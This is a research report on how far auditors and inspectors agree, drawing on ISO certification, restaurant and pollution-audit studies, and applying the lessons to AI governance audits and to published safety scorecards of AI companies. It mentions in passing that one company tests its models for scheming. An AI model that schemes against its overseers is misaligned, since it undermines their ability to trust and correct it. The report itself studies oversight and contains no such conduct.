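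Under ISO/IEC 17021, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. QMII's *Why Companies Fail Their First ISO 9001 Certification Audit* explains that the certification body must verify that the company has corrected a major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the correction and a plan to prevent a repeat. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify. That person may question an odd grade, but can't easily notice a problem that the auditor never wrote down.

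### What the standards leave to the auditor

ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require a company's corrective actions to be "appropriate to the effects of the nonconformities encountered", and both require the company to review whether those actions were effective. After the late signature, the AI company might remind the executive to sign on time, or change its software so that nobody can release a model without her signature. A reminder is appropriate if the late signature was a clerical slip, but not if the gate failed. Auditors can also disagree about whether the reminder was effective. If the company has launched one model since then and she signed on time, one auditor may be satisfied and another may want to see more launches.

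ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems, and assess their possible consequences for individuals and society. The company must also compare its own measures with 38 reference controls and justify leaving any out. The auditor judges whether these processes exist, whether staff follow them and whether they work, but does not have to test a model. The control closest to a release gate requires the company to have a deployment plan and to meet "appropriate" requirements before deployment. The company largely decides what those requirements are. If it sets weak ones and meets them, whether it conforms depends on how the auditor reads "appropriate".

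The company also proposes the boundaries of the system it wants certified, and might leave out the research model that bypassed the gate. Both auditors should disagree less about scope because they start from the same boundary, but they still have to judge borderline cases. For example, one Norwegian certificate covered only a hospital's emergency department, and the auditor and the hospital's purchasing staff had to discuss how far to evaluate outside suppliers.

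The guidance on severity is thin too. Under ISO 19011, auditors can grade nonconformities according to the organisation's context and risks. In *Severity of Findings*, a post on a forum for quality professionals, Thomas (2024) quoted this passage and asked where to find more guidance. Thomas's organisation had long sorted findings into four categories but still needed to define the criteria for each.

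### What auditors do on site

In 2012 and 2013, Johannesen spent about 59 hours watching three lead auditors from one Norwegian certification body audit a clinic for internal services, a whole hospital and the emergency department. None used a prepared list of questions. Two took notes and kept track of topics with a template based on ISO 9001, while the third used no template and only occasionally jotted down a few words. *Certification as support for resilience?* (Johannesen, Lindøe and Wiig, 2020) also reports interviews with nine of the body's auditors and managers, one of whom said, "We do not walk around with the standard".

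The three auditors nearly always interviewed people in groups. At the clinic, at least four people were always in the room, and a manager usually answered. One auditor said that people felt safer in a group and could check their answers with each other. But people in a group may also avoid subjects their manager would rather not discuss. At the AI company, an engineer who knows that the research model skipped the release gate might not mention it in front of the executive. An auditor who speaks to the engineer alone is more likely to hear about it.

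Many of the problems raised in these conversations never became nonconformities. In the third audit, the manager of a technical department admitted that staff seldom revised their risk assessments after acting on them. The auditor asked about this, and by the end of the visit the manager had concluded that the assessments should be more "alive". The auditor did not record a nonconformity, though a stricter colleague might have. Another of the three auditors estimated that checking was only about 30% of her work. All three also saw it as their job to help the hospitals improve, although ISO/IEC 17021 forbids auditors to recommend specific solutions.

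Each auditor visited a different organisation, so the observations can't show whether they would have agreed. The certification body also chose which auditors to put forward. However, one of its staff said that occasionally one auditor had seen nothing wrong at a place and the next had found "a lot of noncompliance and many shortcomings". The body used checklists, internal checks and regular calibration to try to keep its auditors consistent, but its written routines mostly covered the work before and after the visit.

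Auditors can also agree because they arrive with the same expectations. Kuceja (2017), in *Quality management system auditing*, recorded five ISO 9001 audits of small companies and interviewed the auditors about their reasoning. The auditors had a detailed idea of what they should find, whatever the company did, and seemed to take little interest in its structure, policy or individual processes. They looked more at the results of a process than at how it worked. Kuceja concluded that a certificate does not guarantee that a company meets ISO 9001. Five audits are too few to show how common this is. But two auditors who both expect to see a signed release form could easily agree that the AI company's gate works without asking whether the executive is free to refuse.

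### Grading and closing a finding

The clearest figures on severity come from a South African nuclear power station. Simons (2016), in *An exploratory analysis of quality management audit findings*, asked eleven of its in-house quality auditors to grade the same 40 findings from earlier audits as high, medium or low. They were not unanimous on any finding, and 25 findings received all three grades. Based on the individual grades in the thesis, two auditors picked at random agreed about 50% of the time, compared with 41% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.14). Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and only about 5% of pairs were split between high and low. An earlier audit team had graded one of the findings high, but none of the eleven did.

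As in the vignette studies, these auditors had only a short description of each finding and could not ask for more information. Some blamed the station's vague criteria, and one called medium the "go to" rating. They also differed over what a grade should reflect. The station's procedure based grades on significance and consequence, but half of the auditors in a related survey said they also considered the cause.

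Auditors can also change the severity of their findings by combining them. One of the Norwegian interviewees had "merged 20 and made two", because two big nonconformities can be much more serious than ten small ones. This is reasonable, but it makes auditors hard to compare. In a study that counts violations, like the one of factory audits, this auditor would look ten times as lenient as a colleague who listed all 20. Yet the merged version might be harsher for the company, because it has to correct major nonconformities before it gets a certificate, whereas for 20 minor ones the certification body could accept plans to correct them.

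The certification body then has to decide whether the company's response is good enough. Piek (2019), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of non-conformance reporting systems of ISO 14001 certification auditing*, graded 102 nonconformity reports that one body in South Africa had produced for 47 clients. Overall, 93% were satisfactory, but more than half of all the reports were only barely so. The analysis of causes was the weakest part, and was unsatisfactory in 77% of the reports. The body had accepted causes stated without any analysis, and sometimes corrective action plans that gave no cause at all. A body that accepts such responses might accept that the AI company's executive forgot to sign, and never learn that the chief executive had told her the launch date would not move. Piek did not test whether another auditor would have written the same reports, but a body that insisted on an analysis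 could reach a different decision on the same response.

### Comparing certification bodies

Certification bodies also write their own audit procedures. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024), in *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, interviewed managers at three of the ten accredited bodies they identified in South Africa. The managers had attended the same training in ISO 19011 but interpreted some clauses differently, so their procedures differed. Freelance auditors who work for several bodies have to switch between these procedures.

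Some of the practices the three managers described could easily affect a verdict. Auditors normally checked on site that the information a client first supplied was accurate, but sometimes skipped this for clients they knew. They checked that the client had put its procedures into practice, but not always that the procedures produced the right results. Some people in the trade saw no conflict of interest in helping a client build its management system and then auditing it. The managers were also owners and lead auditors, which makes it harder to keep the certification decision separate from the audit. But Sepeng and colleagues did not compare verdicts, and three managers can't represent the whole industry, especially as the other seven certification bodies did not take part.

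Clients seem fairly content with their auditors' consistency. *Audit and certification* (Castka, 2013) surveyed 725 certified organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Asked whether their auditors were consistent, clients of the seven ISO 9001 certification bodies with the most responses gave average scores between 3.93 and 4.36 out of 5. These scores are weak evidence that different auditors would agree, because a company seldom knows what another certification body would have concluded. Clients may also have taken "consistent" to mean only that the auditor behaves the same way every year.

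Monash University's *Selection, experience and satisfaction with ISO 9001 certification body and auditors* summarises a later survey of 596 firms, in which quality of service and strict auditing had the strongest links with the benefits firms reported. This is some reassurance that not every client wants the most lenient auditor. However, only 12% of the firms approached replied, and firms that take quality seriously may both choose strict auditors and benefit more from certification. Most firms still sought certification for external reasons, such as a customer's demand.

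The UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO, 2016) drew on visits to certified organisations in several countries. The Auditor, a trade publication, reports that the visitors found notable differences between companies certified by different bodies. As with restaurants and factories, part of the difference may come from the companies themselves.

McNeil, an experienced auditor, came closer to a direct comparison in a 2020 article. He took 100 audits that a defence contractor's own team had made of its suppliers between 2014 and 2019, and compared them with the certification bodies' reports on the same suppliers:

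| ISO 9001 requirement | Contractor's audits with a nonconformity | Certification bodies' audits with a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewing contracts and customers' requirements** | Almost a third | 0% |
| **Controlling the supplier's own suppliers** | More than half | 3% |

The gap is very large, but the comparison exaggerates it. McNeil chose these two requirements partly because the contractor's team often found suppliers failing them. The two sets of audits also took place at different times, and the contractor had good reason to examine its own contracts most closely. Its auditors reviewed the certification bodies' reports during their own audits, so they knew what those bodies had found. Even so, a customer that relied on the certificates alone would have learned almost nothing about these problems.

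No published study seems to have sent two certification bodies to audit the same organisation without either knowing the other's findings. ISO/IEC 42001 audits use the same method as other ISO management system audits, so nobody can say how often an AI developer certified by one body would be refused by another. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply when companies change certification body, as about 20% of those in Castka's survey had done. Two of the three Norwegian organisations Johannesen observed were changing body at the time and had to undergo a full review. If the new auditors finished their work before reading the old reports, the researcher could compare the two sets of findings. As with the American re-inspections, the researcher would have to check which problems already existed at the first audit.

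### Variation by design

Many people in the industry don't see differences between auditors as a defect. ISO 9001 has to suit a hospital as well as a factory, so its requirements are general and the auditor has to apply them to each organisation. In a draft revision of ISO 19011, ISO (2025) tells auditors to adapt the guidance "as appropriate" to the scope, complexity and scale of the audit. Johannesen and colleagues reviewed guidance notes that warn against treating ISO 9001 as a "tick-off" list and encourage auditors to consider how mature the organisation's system is. The same flexibility makes sense for AI. A ten-person firm that adapts a chatbot for dentists does not need the release procedure of a company training frontier models, so one fixed checklist would be too demanding for the firm or too lax for the company.

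This is a good reason to judge different companies differently, but not to reach different verdicts on the same company. Two auditors could both adapt the standard to the ten-person firm and agree on what it needs. In practice they may disagree, because each has to decide how mature the firm is and how much to expect of it. Schröeder (2025) argues that the current standards give too little guidance on how to audit a quality management system, and proposes a process model that could form the basis of a common method.

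The Norwegian interviewees went further and said that changing auditors could be worthwhile, because one may see problems or opportunities that another does not. A hospital that wants to improve does benefit, since it gets two sets of ideas. But a customer or regulator who relies on the certificate sees only that the organization passed, and can't tell whether another auditor would have failed it. Under ISO/IEC 17021, certification aims to give all parties confidence that a management system meets the requirements, and audits should be consistent. Auditors can vary their questions and suggestions without undermining that confidence, as long as they would reach the same decision on the certificate.

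## Experiments that try to change inspectors' verdicts

The Norwegian certification body used regular calibration to keep its auditors consistent. In calibration, assessors judge the same cases, compare their results and agree on how to interpret the criteria. Other organisations rely on checklists or on rules about who pays the auditor, but few have run experiments to test whether these methods work. Two studies from a US health department and one from pollution auditing in India come closest.

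### Joint visits in Seattle and King County

The public health department for Seattle and King County inspects about 11,000 food businesses. By 2014 it was considering posting ratings at restaurant entrances, and inconsistent inspections would have made those ratings unreliable. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the department's food programme, therefore designed a randomised trial of a method that Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, calls peer review.

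The researchers randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review, while the other half carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the first group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. Under the ground rules listed by Elias (2017) in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, each pair visited full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading. They scored each restaurant separately, then discussed their differences.

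Pairs of health inspectors who inspected the same kitchen at the same time disagreed in about 60% of inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) explains that pairs cited major items of the health code differently even when they agreed about the risk. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw that the Caesar salad dressing contained raw eggs, but disagreed about whether this was a violation.

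The 60% is a share of whole inspections, so it looks worse than a figure for single items would. With about 25 critical items on a score sheet, two inspectors who agreed on each item about 96% of the time would still disagree on at least one in roughly 60% of inspections, if disagreements on different items were independent. But inspectors rarely cite most critical items, so even 96% agreement on them would not be impressive.

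The inspectors met every week to discuss the items that had caused the most confusion, and the department used the results to write guidance and training material. Elias's slides include an exercise on a rule that lets restaurants keep perishable food unrefrigerated for up to four hours. The exercise splits the rule into five conditions and sets out how much discretion inspectors have on each:

| Condition | Inspector's discretion |
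|---|---|
| **Food is for immediate use or ready to eat** | None |
| **Restaurant has written procedures** | Some, on how detailed they must be |
| **Food starts at the right temperature** | Only on how to check it |
| **Food carries a time mark** | Only on how the restaurant marks it |
| **Staff cook, serve or discard it within four hours** | None |

Inspectors then apply the table to short cases. In one case, a school cafeteria has posted its procedures and throws away leftovers after an hour, but it put canned beans in the salad bar at room temperature. The inspector must fail it. In another, a restaurant marks its cooked meat properly but can't find its written procedures, and inspectors have not seen it use the rule before. The inspector "could" pass the restaurant and ask for the procedures by the next visit, so two inspectors might still reach different verdicts.

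Similar guidance for AI auditors might strictly require an executive to approve a launch beforehand, but give auditors some discretion over what counts as a record of her approval. The two auditors with the late signature would then have to decide whether the message thread shows approval or only discussion, which is a much narrower question than whether the company has a "working process".

### Did inspectors become more consistent?

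The researchers compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. According to Ho, the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which also brought them closer to their stricter colleagues. For example, suppose one inspector averages two violations per visit and another averages four. If the first starts to average three, the overall average rises by 17% and the gap between them halves.

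The evidence that inspectors became more alike is weaker than the evidence that they cited more violations. In the abstract of the 2017 article, Ho says only that peer review "appeared to decrease variability across inspectors", although later accounts are less cautious. An average based on 28,000 inspections can be precise, but the precision of an estimate of how much inspectors differ depends mainly on the number of inspectors. The department had nearly 40 in 2005. With 20 in each group, a simple comparison after the trial would be statistically significant only if the variance between inspectors were about 60% lower in the peer review group. Adjusting for each inspector's earlier record would help, but the estimate would still be imprecise. The inspections also show only how strict inspectors were in general, not whether two inspectors would have agreed more often about the same kitchen.

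The extra citations were probably an improvement, because the department's inspectors had been missing many violations. Ho, Sherman and Wyman report in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* that these inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, whereas inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal food regulator, observed them in 76% of visits for a separate study. But inspectors who cite more do not necessarily judge better. After their meeting, the Dutch nursing home inspectors agreed more with each other but became too strict on professionalism. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviews experiments on how scientists assess one another's work and concludes that they show changes in behaviour more clearly than improvements in judgment.

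The trial tested joint visits, discussion and guidance together, so it can't show what written guidance would achieve alone. This matters for AI auditing because publishing guidance would be much cheaper than sending auditors out in pairs.

Some of the benefit probably came from watching colleagues gather evidence. Three inspectors mentioned learning from a colleague who routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. Inspectors who only discussed written cases would be less likely to pick up this habit. Someone auditing an AI system might similarly learn from a colleague to interview engineers without their managers in the room.

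Inspectors liked peer review, although many staff had feared it would cause tension, and one described an earlier attempt to standardise inspections as "torture". Elias estimated that peer review increased the time each inspector spends on training and quality assurance from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7% to 9% of working time. The department extended it to everyone, including the control group, which left no comparison group with which to measure how long the effects last.

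### Ratings that allow for strict inspectors

Ho and Elias report that inspectors still differed substantially after the trial. The department therefore designed its restaurant ratings, introduced in 2017, to depend less on who had inspected. It averaged up to four inspections and counted only critical violations, because inspectors cited these much more reliably than noncritical ones (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021, *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*). It also ranked each restaurant against others in the same ZIP code. The department mostly assigned inspectors by ZIP code, so this largely compared restaurants that had the same inspector.

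Suppose two restaurants both average 10 points for critical violations, where more points are worse. The first is in an area where the average is 15, and the second is in an area where it is 5. The first restaurant gets the better rating, which is fair if its inspector is stricter. But if restaurants in its area really are dirtier, the adjustment hides the difference from diners. The method was contentious with elected officials and hard to explain to the public, but Ho and Elias saw few alternatives.

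There are too few leading AI developers for this adjustment to work in their audits. A ranking also wouldn't show whether a company can stop an unsafe release, because even the company with the best release gate among an auditor's clients might be unable to.

Posting the ratings seems to have made inspectors more lenient. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, randomised the order in which four parts of the county received the ratings. For 18 months, a separate team with FDA training observed restaurants without rating them or reporting violations. The researchers found no appreciable effect on food poisoning or on how restaurants handled food. But the department's inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although restaurants' practices apparently had not changed.

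Handan-Nader and colleagues say the ratings "may have" had this effect, while Ho and Elias treat it as established. The effect is plausible because a restaurant could now lose its rating over a critical violation, as well as having to correct it. Ranking restaurants limits the damage, because their order stays the same if an inspector becomes equally lenient with all of them. In an audit with a fixed pass mark, the same leniency could turn a fail into a pass. AI auditors might agree on a strict reading of the criteria in a training session, where their verdicts have no consequences, and then apply a more lenient one when a verdict could show that a client had broken the law.

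### A checklist that changed little

Much of the reputation of checklists comes from surgery. In a well-known study of eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 11% to 7% after the hospitals introduced a checklist. But they also received training and data on their own failures, so the checklist may not have caused the whole drop.

Ho and colleagues found a case that came closer to isolating the effect of a checklist. Before 2005, food inspectors in Seattle and King County wrote down violations from memory in a blank space on the form. A new form then required them to mark every critical item as in or out of compliance, but they still recorded noncritical violations from memory. Many rules changed at the same time, so the researchers analysed only 15 items whose meaning had stayed the same. If the checklist reminded inspectors to look for critical violations, citations for critical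 violations should have risen relative to those for noncritical violations.

Across 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors, the checklist's estimated effect on citations was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 0.7 percentage points for the median item. Inspectors cited the average critical item in only about 1% of inspections, so the relative change is more informative. The published coefficients suggest that the checklist changed the odds of a citation by no more than about 15% in either direction, slightly less than the 17% to 19% increase in citations from peer review. Ho and colleagues also found no evidence that the checklist made inspectors more alike.

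Changing an item's label seems to have mattered more. The revision reclassified one requirement, food safety training for all employees, as critical and moved it from near the end of the form to second place. The requirement did not change, but inspectors cited violations of it in 11% of inspections, up from 7.5%. The item was also added to the checklist, so the new label may not explain the whole increase. Ho and colleagues doubt that the change made food safer, because the evidence that such training improves hygiene is mixed.

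The people who write criteria for AI audits should therefore be careful about what they label critical. If they label the executive's signature critical, auditors will probably record more late signatures but may pay less attention to whether she could refuse a launch, which is harder to check and more important.

A checklist might still help AI auditors more than it helped these inspectors, who mostly knew the items already. By 2017, the department's median inspector had been there for 15 years, while most AI auditors will be new to their criteria. A checklist could at least ensure that they open all six release files, though it would not settle whether the message thread makes up for the late signature.

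### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a package of four changes:

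- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit would usually cost.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

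Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a type of air pollution, they put only 7% of factories over the limit, while the rechecks put 59% over it. Many auditors seem to have chosen a number that looked safe without measuring anything, because their readings clustered just below the limit:

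| | Auditors' readings just below the particulate limit | Rechecks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **New system** | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The remaining cluster below the limit shows that some false reports continued. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator imposed its harshest penalties on factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

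Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories under the new one. These firms could therefore measure accurately but chose not to when the factory hired and paid them. The old system already had rules meant to prevent this. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, they could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports.

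The study of supplier factories found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid. The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence that the commercial relationship between auditor and client matters, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. But it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced all four changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution rose sharply under the new system when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately.

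AI developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The trial supports having someone else choose and pay the auditors, but Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, and there may be only a few firms that audit AI.

Rechecking would be harder to copy in AI governance audits. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap usually meant that the auditor was wrong. A second opinion on whether an AI company's safety team has enough authority is just another judgment. If auditors' pay depended on matching it, they would have a reason to predict the second auditor's opinion instead of reporting their own. A regulator could safely base pay on rechecks of facts, such as the date of a signature or whether the auditor opened all six release files, and leave judgments out of the formula.

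### Why one remedy is not enough

Calibration, checklists and payment reforms each address a different cause of disagreement. Calibration changes how inspectors interpret the criteria, a checklist reminds them to check things they might forget, and a change in payment or assignment changes their incentives to report what they find. Two auditors could disagree about the AI company for any of these reasons. One might not open the sixth release file, might open it and decide that the message thread is good enough, or might see a serious failure and call it minor to keep the client.

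The King County inspectors already had much of what the Gujarat trial introduced. They worked for the government, and restaurants could not choose them. They still disagreed in 60% of joint inspections, so independence alone can't be expected to make auditors agree. The Gujarat auditors had a numerical limit and standard ways to measure pollution, but many still reported false numbers, so a meeting to discuss what the limit meant would have achieved little.

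A regulator could find out which problem it has before choosing a remedy. If auditors disagree about the same folder when no client is involved, they probably need clearer criteria or calibration. If they agree about the folder but are more lenient with companies that pay them, the regulator should change how auditors are paid or chosen.

None of these experiments tested a verdict on how a whole organisation manages risk. They counted kitchen violations or compared pollution readings, and the results depended on thousands of inspections or measurements. There will not be enough audits of AI developers for a similar trial, but researchers could still test calibration with written cases. They could randomly assign half the auditors to joint training, then ask all of them to judge the same new cases alone. This would add the randomised comparison that the Dutch study of nursing home inspectors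 lacked, although it would not test how auditors gather evidence.

The cases used to train auditors would need reference answers from people outside the training. In King County, the FDA's figures gave independent reason to think that inspectors had been too lenient. AI auditing has nothing comparable yet, so a calibration session could teach every auditor the same mistake, especially if it relies on examples from companies that want a lenient reading.

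## AI companies and systems judged by more than one assessor

Several organisations publish grades for AI companies, often the same ones. Graders who read only public documents can't tell whether an executive signed a release file late or whether anyone uses the release gate. But their grades can show how much they agree about the same developers.

### Seven reviewers with the same evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the experts' grades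 in each domain and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

As in the vignette studies, all the reviewers judged the same evidence, so comparing their grades could directly show how far experts agree about AI companies. But the Institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish their range. Google DeepMind's C for current harms could mean that every reviewer gave it a C, or that some gave it an A and others an F. With nine companies, six domains and seven reviewers, there could be up to 378 grades. The Institute could publish the spread for each company and domain without naming any reviewers.

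A company gets an F in a domain if its average grade is below 0.7. If all seven reviewers graded that domain, at most one of them can have given that company a B− or better. The reviewers must therefore have largely agreed that DeepSeek and Mistral did badly on safety frameworks, which is not surprising, since neither company has published one. Averages in the middle of the scale could come from reviewers who disagreed much more.

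The reviewers' comments suggest that they did not all look for the same things. On risk assessment, two praised OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and autonomous research. On current harms, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although several other companies also had defence partnerships and xAI had committed to military uses "without ideological constraints". Reviewers may have considered these partnerships without mentioning them. Still, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

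A small disagreement between reviewers can change a company's grade when its score is near a boundary. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Its grade is a C in the grade table but a C+ in the text. In a domain graded by all seven reviewers, one reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher would have raised its overall score by 1/42, or about 0.024, roughly enough for a C+. A single reviewer has more effect on the score in a domain that fewer people graded.

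The panel can also change between editions, so a company's grade can fall slightly even if its practices have not changed. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance, joined the panel for this edition. If a new reviewer graded every company a full letter lower than the other six, every overall score would fall by about 0.14. Nothing suggests that Trager did this.

### Meta on three scorecards

Two other organisations graded some of the same companies in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria, each marked from 0% to 100%. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclose each of 100 kinds of information, such as the energy used to train a model or the protection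 offered to whistleblowers.

Only five companies appear on all three scorecards. Among those five, they rank as follows:

| | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 1st (2.66) | 1st (34%) | 1st |
| **OpenAI** | 2nd (2.28) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3rd (2.01) | 4th (20%) | 2nd |
| **Meta** | 4th (1.32) | 3rd (21%) | 4th |
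| **xAI** | 5th (0.65) | 5th (16%) | 5th |

All three scorecards put eight of the ten possible pairs of these five companies in the same order. This is encouraging, though some of the pairs, such as Anthropic and xAI, are easy to rank. Anthropic comes first of the five on all three scorecards, but its scores are not high. It gets a C+, a score of 34%, and a place in the middle group on transparency, far behind IBM's 95 out of 100. Neither of the other two scorecards includes IBM.

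Meta's ranking varies by assessor. The Future of Life Institute gives it a D+ and Google DeepMind a C, but SaferAI scores Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind. On transparency, Meta is in a middle group of seven companies whose scores average 36, and its own score is half what it was the year before.

Most of this comes from differences in scope. Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, and not other documents such as research papers and the reports that accompany new models. They found that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also considered research, test results and actual harms. They gave Meta a D− for current harms, and one reviewer cited its record on children's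 safety and a $375 million jury finding. Meta also got an F for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The Transparency Index measures something different from the other assessments. About a third of its indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. A company could disclose all of these and still have no working release gate. DeepSeek is in the index's middle group but gets an F overall from the Future of Life Institute.

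The six months between SaferAI's paper and the summer index don't explain why Meta and Google DeepMind changed places. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as SaferAI's paper, already ranked Google DeepMind third with a C and gave Meta a D.

Weighting matters for one of these two scorecards but not the other. In the summer index, Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no choice of weights for the domains could put Meta ahead. SaferAI's result is more fragile:

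| SaferAI's scores | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 23% | 22% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risks** | 27% | 21% |
| **Treating risks** | 20% | 27% |
| **Governing risks** | 15% | 12% |

SaferAI weights these four dimensions equally. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21%. Someone who thinks safeguards matter more than analysis could therefore accept all of SaferAI's scores and still reverse the companies' ranking.

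The Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain best shows differences of judgment, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but had its own reviewers do the grading. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI had placed Meta ahead, although the gap was small in both assessments. The reviewers mostly agreed with SaferAI on details. They praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", the area in which SaferAI had given Meta the highest score of all 12 companies. They also criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions, and governance was Meta's weakest dimension in SaferAI's scores.

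These judgments were not fully independent, because SaferAI had helped decide what the reviewers looked for and read. The documents had also changed between assessments. For example, SaferAI assessed an Anthropic framework from May 2025, while the summer reviewers criticised the later version for weakening a commitment to pause development. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so comparing the latest ratings would remove some of this difference in timing.

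### How much a framework score depends on the scorer

Stelling and colleagues do not report how often their scorers agreed. One researcher scored the criteria for three dimensions and another scored those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them "until disagreements were minimal". This probably made the scores more consistent, but it does not show whether a different team would have given the same scores.

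Scorers can disagree about how to apply the scale. A framework earns 25% for a criterion it "partially" addresses and 50% for one it "moderately" addresses. One criterion requires a company to define, at least in words, the greatest risk it will accept. Many frameworks describe thresholds with terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, and a scorer has to decide how much credit this deserves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might reach different answers.

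These choices are more likely to change the order of two companies when their scores are close. With 65 criteria, moving one score of average weight from 25% to 50% changes a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points. Two or three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, but even thirty would not erase Anthropic's 13-point lead over Meta. Readers can therefore reasonably trust SaferAI's broad groups of companies more than its ranking of companies with similar scores.

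That assumes the scorers made no consistent error in one company's favour. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the result is fair. Outside scorers could also mark the same frameworks without seeing SaferAI's scores. The frameworks run to little more than a hundred pages, so this study of agreement would take unusually little work.

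Stelling and colleagues describe two broader rubrics by other researchers. One, by Alaga and colleagues (2024), has seven criteria graded from A to F. The other, by Titus, has nine criteria, including clarity and robustness. Neither paper applied its criteria to real frameworks, so neither tested whether graders would agree. Stelling and colleagues argue that a criterion such as robustness doesn't specify what a company must do to satisfy it, so they chose many narrower ones.

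The length of a list of 65 criteria should do less harm than the length of the rulebook in the Braithwaites' research on nursing homes, because someone who reads a framework at a desk can work through it one criterion at a time. The nursing home inspectors had to remember hundreds of rules while walking around a building. An auditor who interviews an AI company's staff would be closer to the inspectors' position.

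### What the Transparency Index measured

The researchers behind the Transparency Index do publish agreement rates. In each edition, two researchers independently decided whether each company deserved the point for each indicator, then discussed their differences:

| Edition | Decisions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 1,000 | 85.2% |
| **2024** | 1,400 | 85.3% |
| **2025** | 1,300 | 89.4% |

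*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also gives a kappa of 0.67. For 2025, kappa would be about 0.78 if both scorers awarded points at roughly the final average rate of 41%. Agreement was much lower among the nuclear power station's auditors, whose severity grades gave a kappa of about 0.14.

The task was also easier. A typical question is whether a company discloses how much computing power it used in a model's final training run, and the document usually either gives the figure or doesn't. The scorers belonged to the team that ran the index, so they knew the indicators, and they judged information the team had already gathered. An auditor deciding whether a safety team has enough authority to stop a launch has none of these advantages. These figures are therefore a better guide to agreement on factual items, such as whether a release file contains a signature, than to agreement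 on a whole company's governance.

With 89.4% agreement, two scorers still disagree on about 11 of the 100 points for each company. If each is equally likely to be the more generous on any disputed point, their totals will typically differ by about three points. If one is consistently stricter, the totals could differ by as much as 11. Most companies in the middle group have scores close enough for these differences to change their order.

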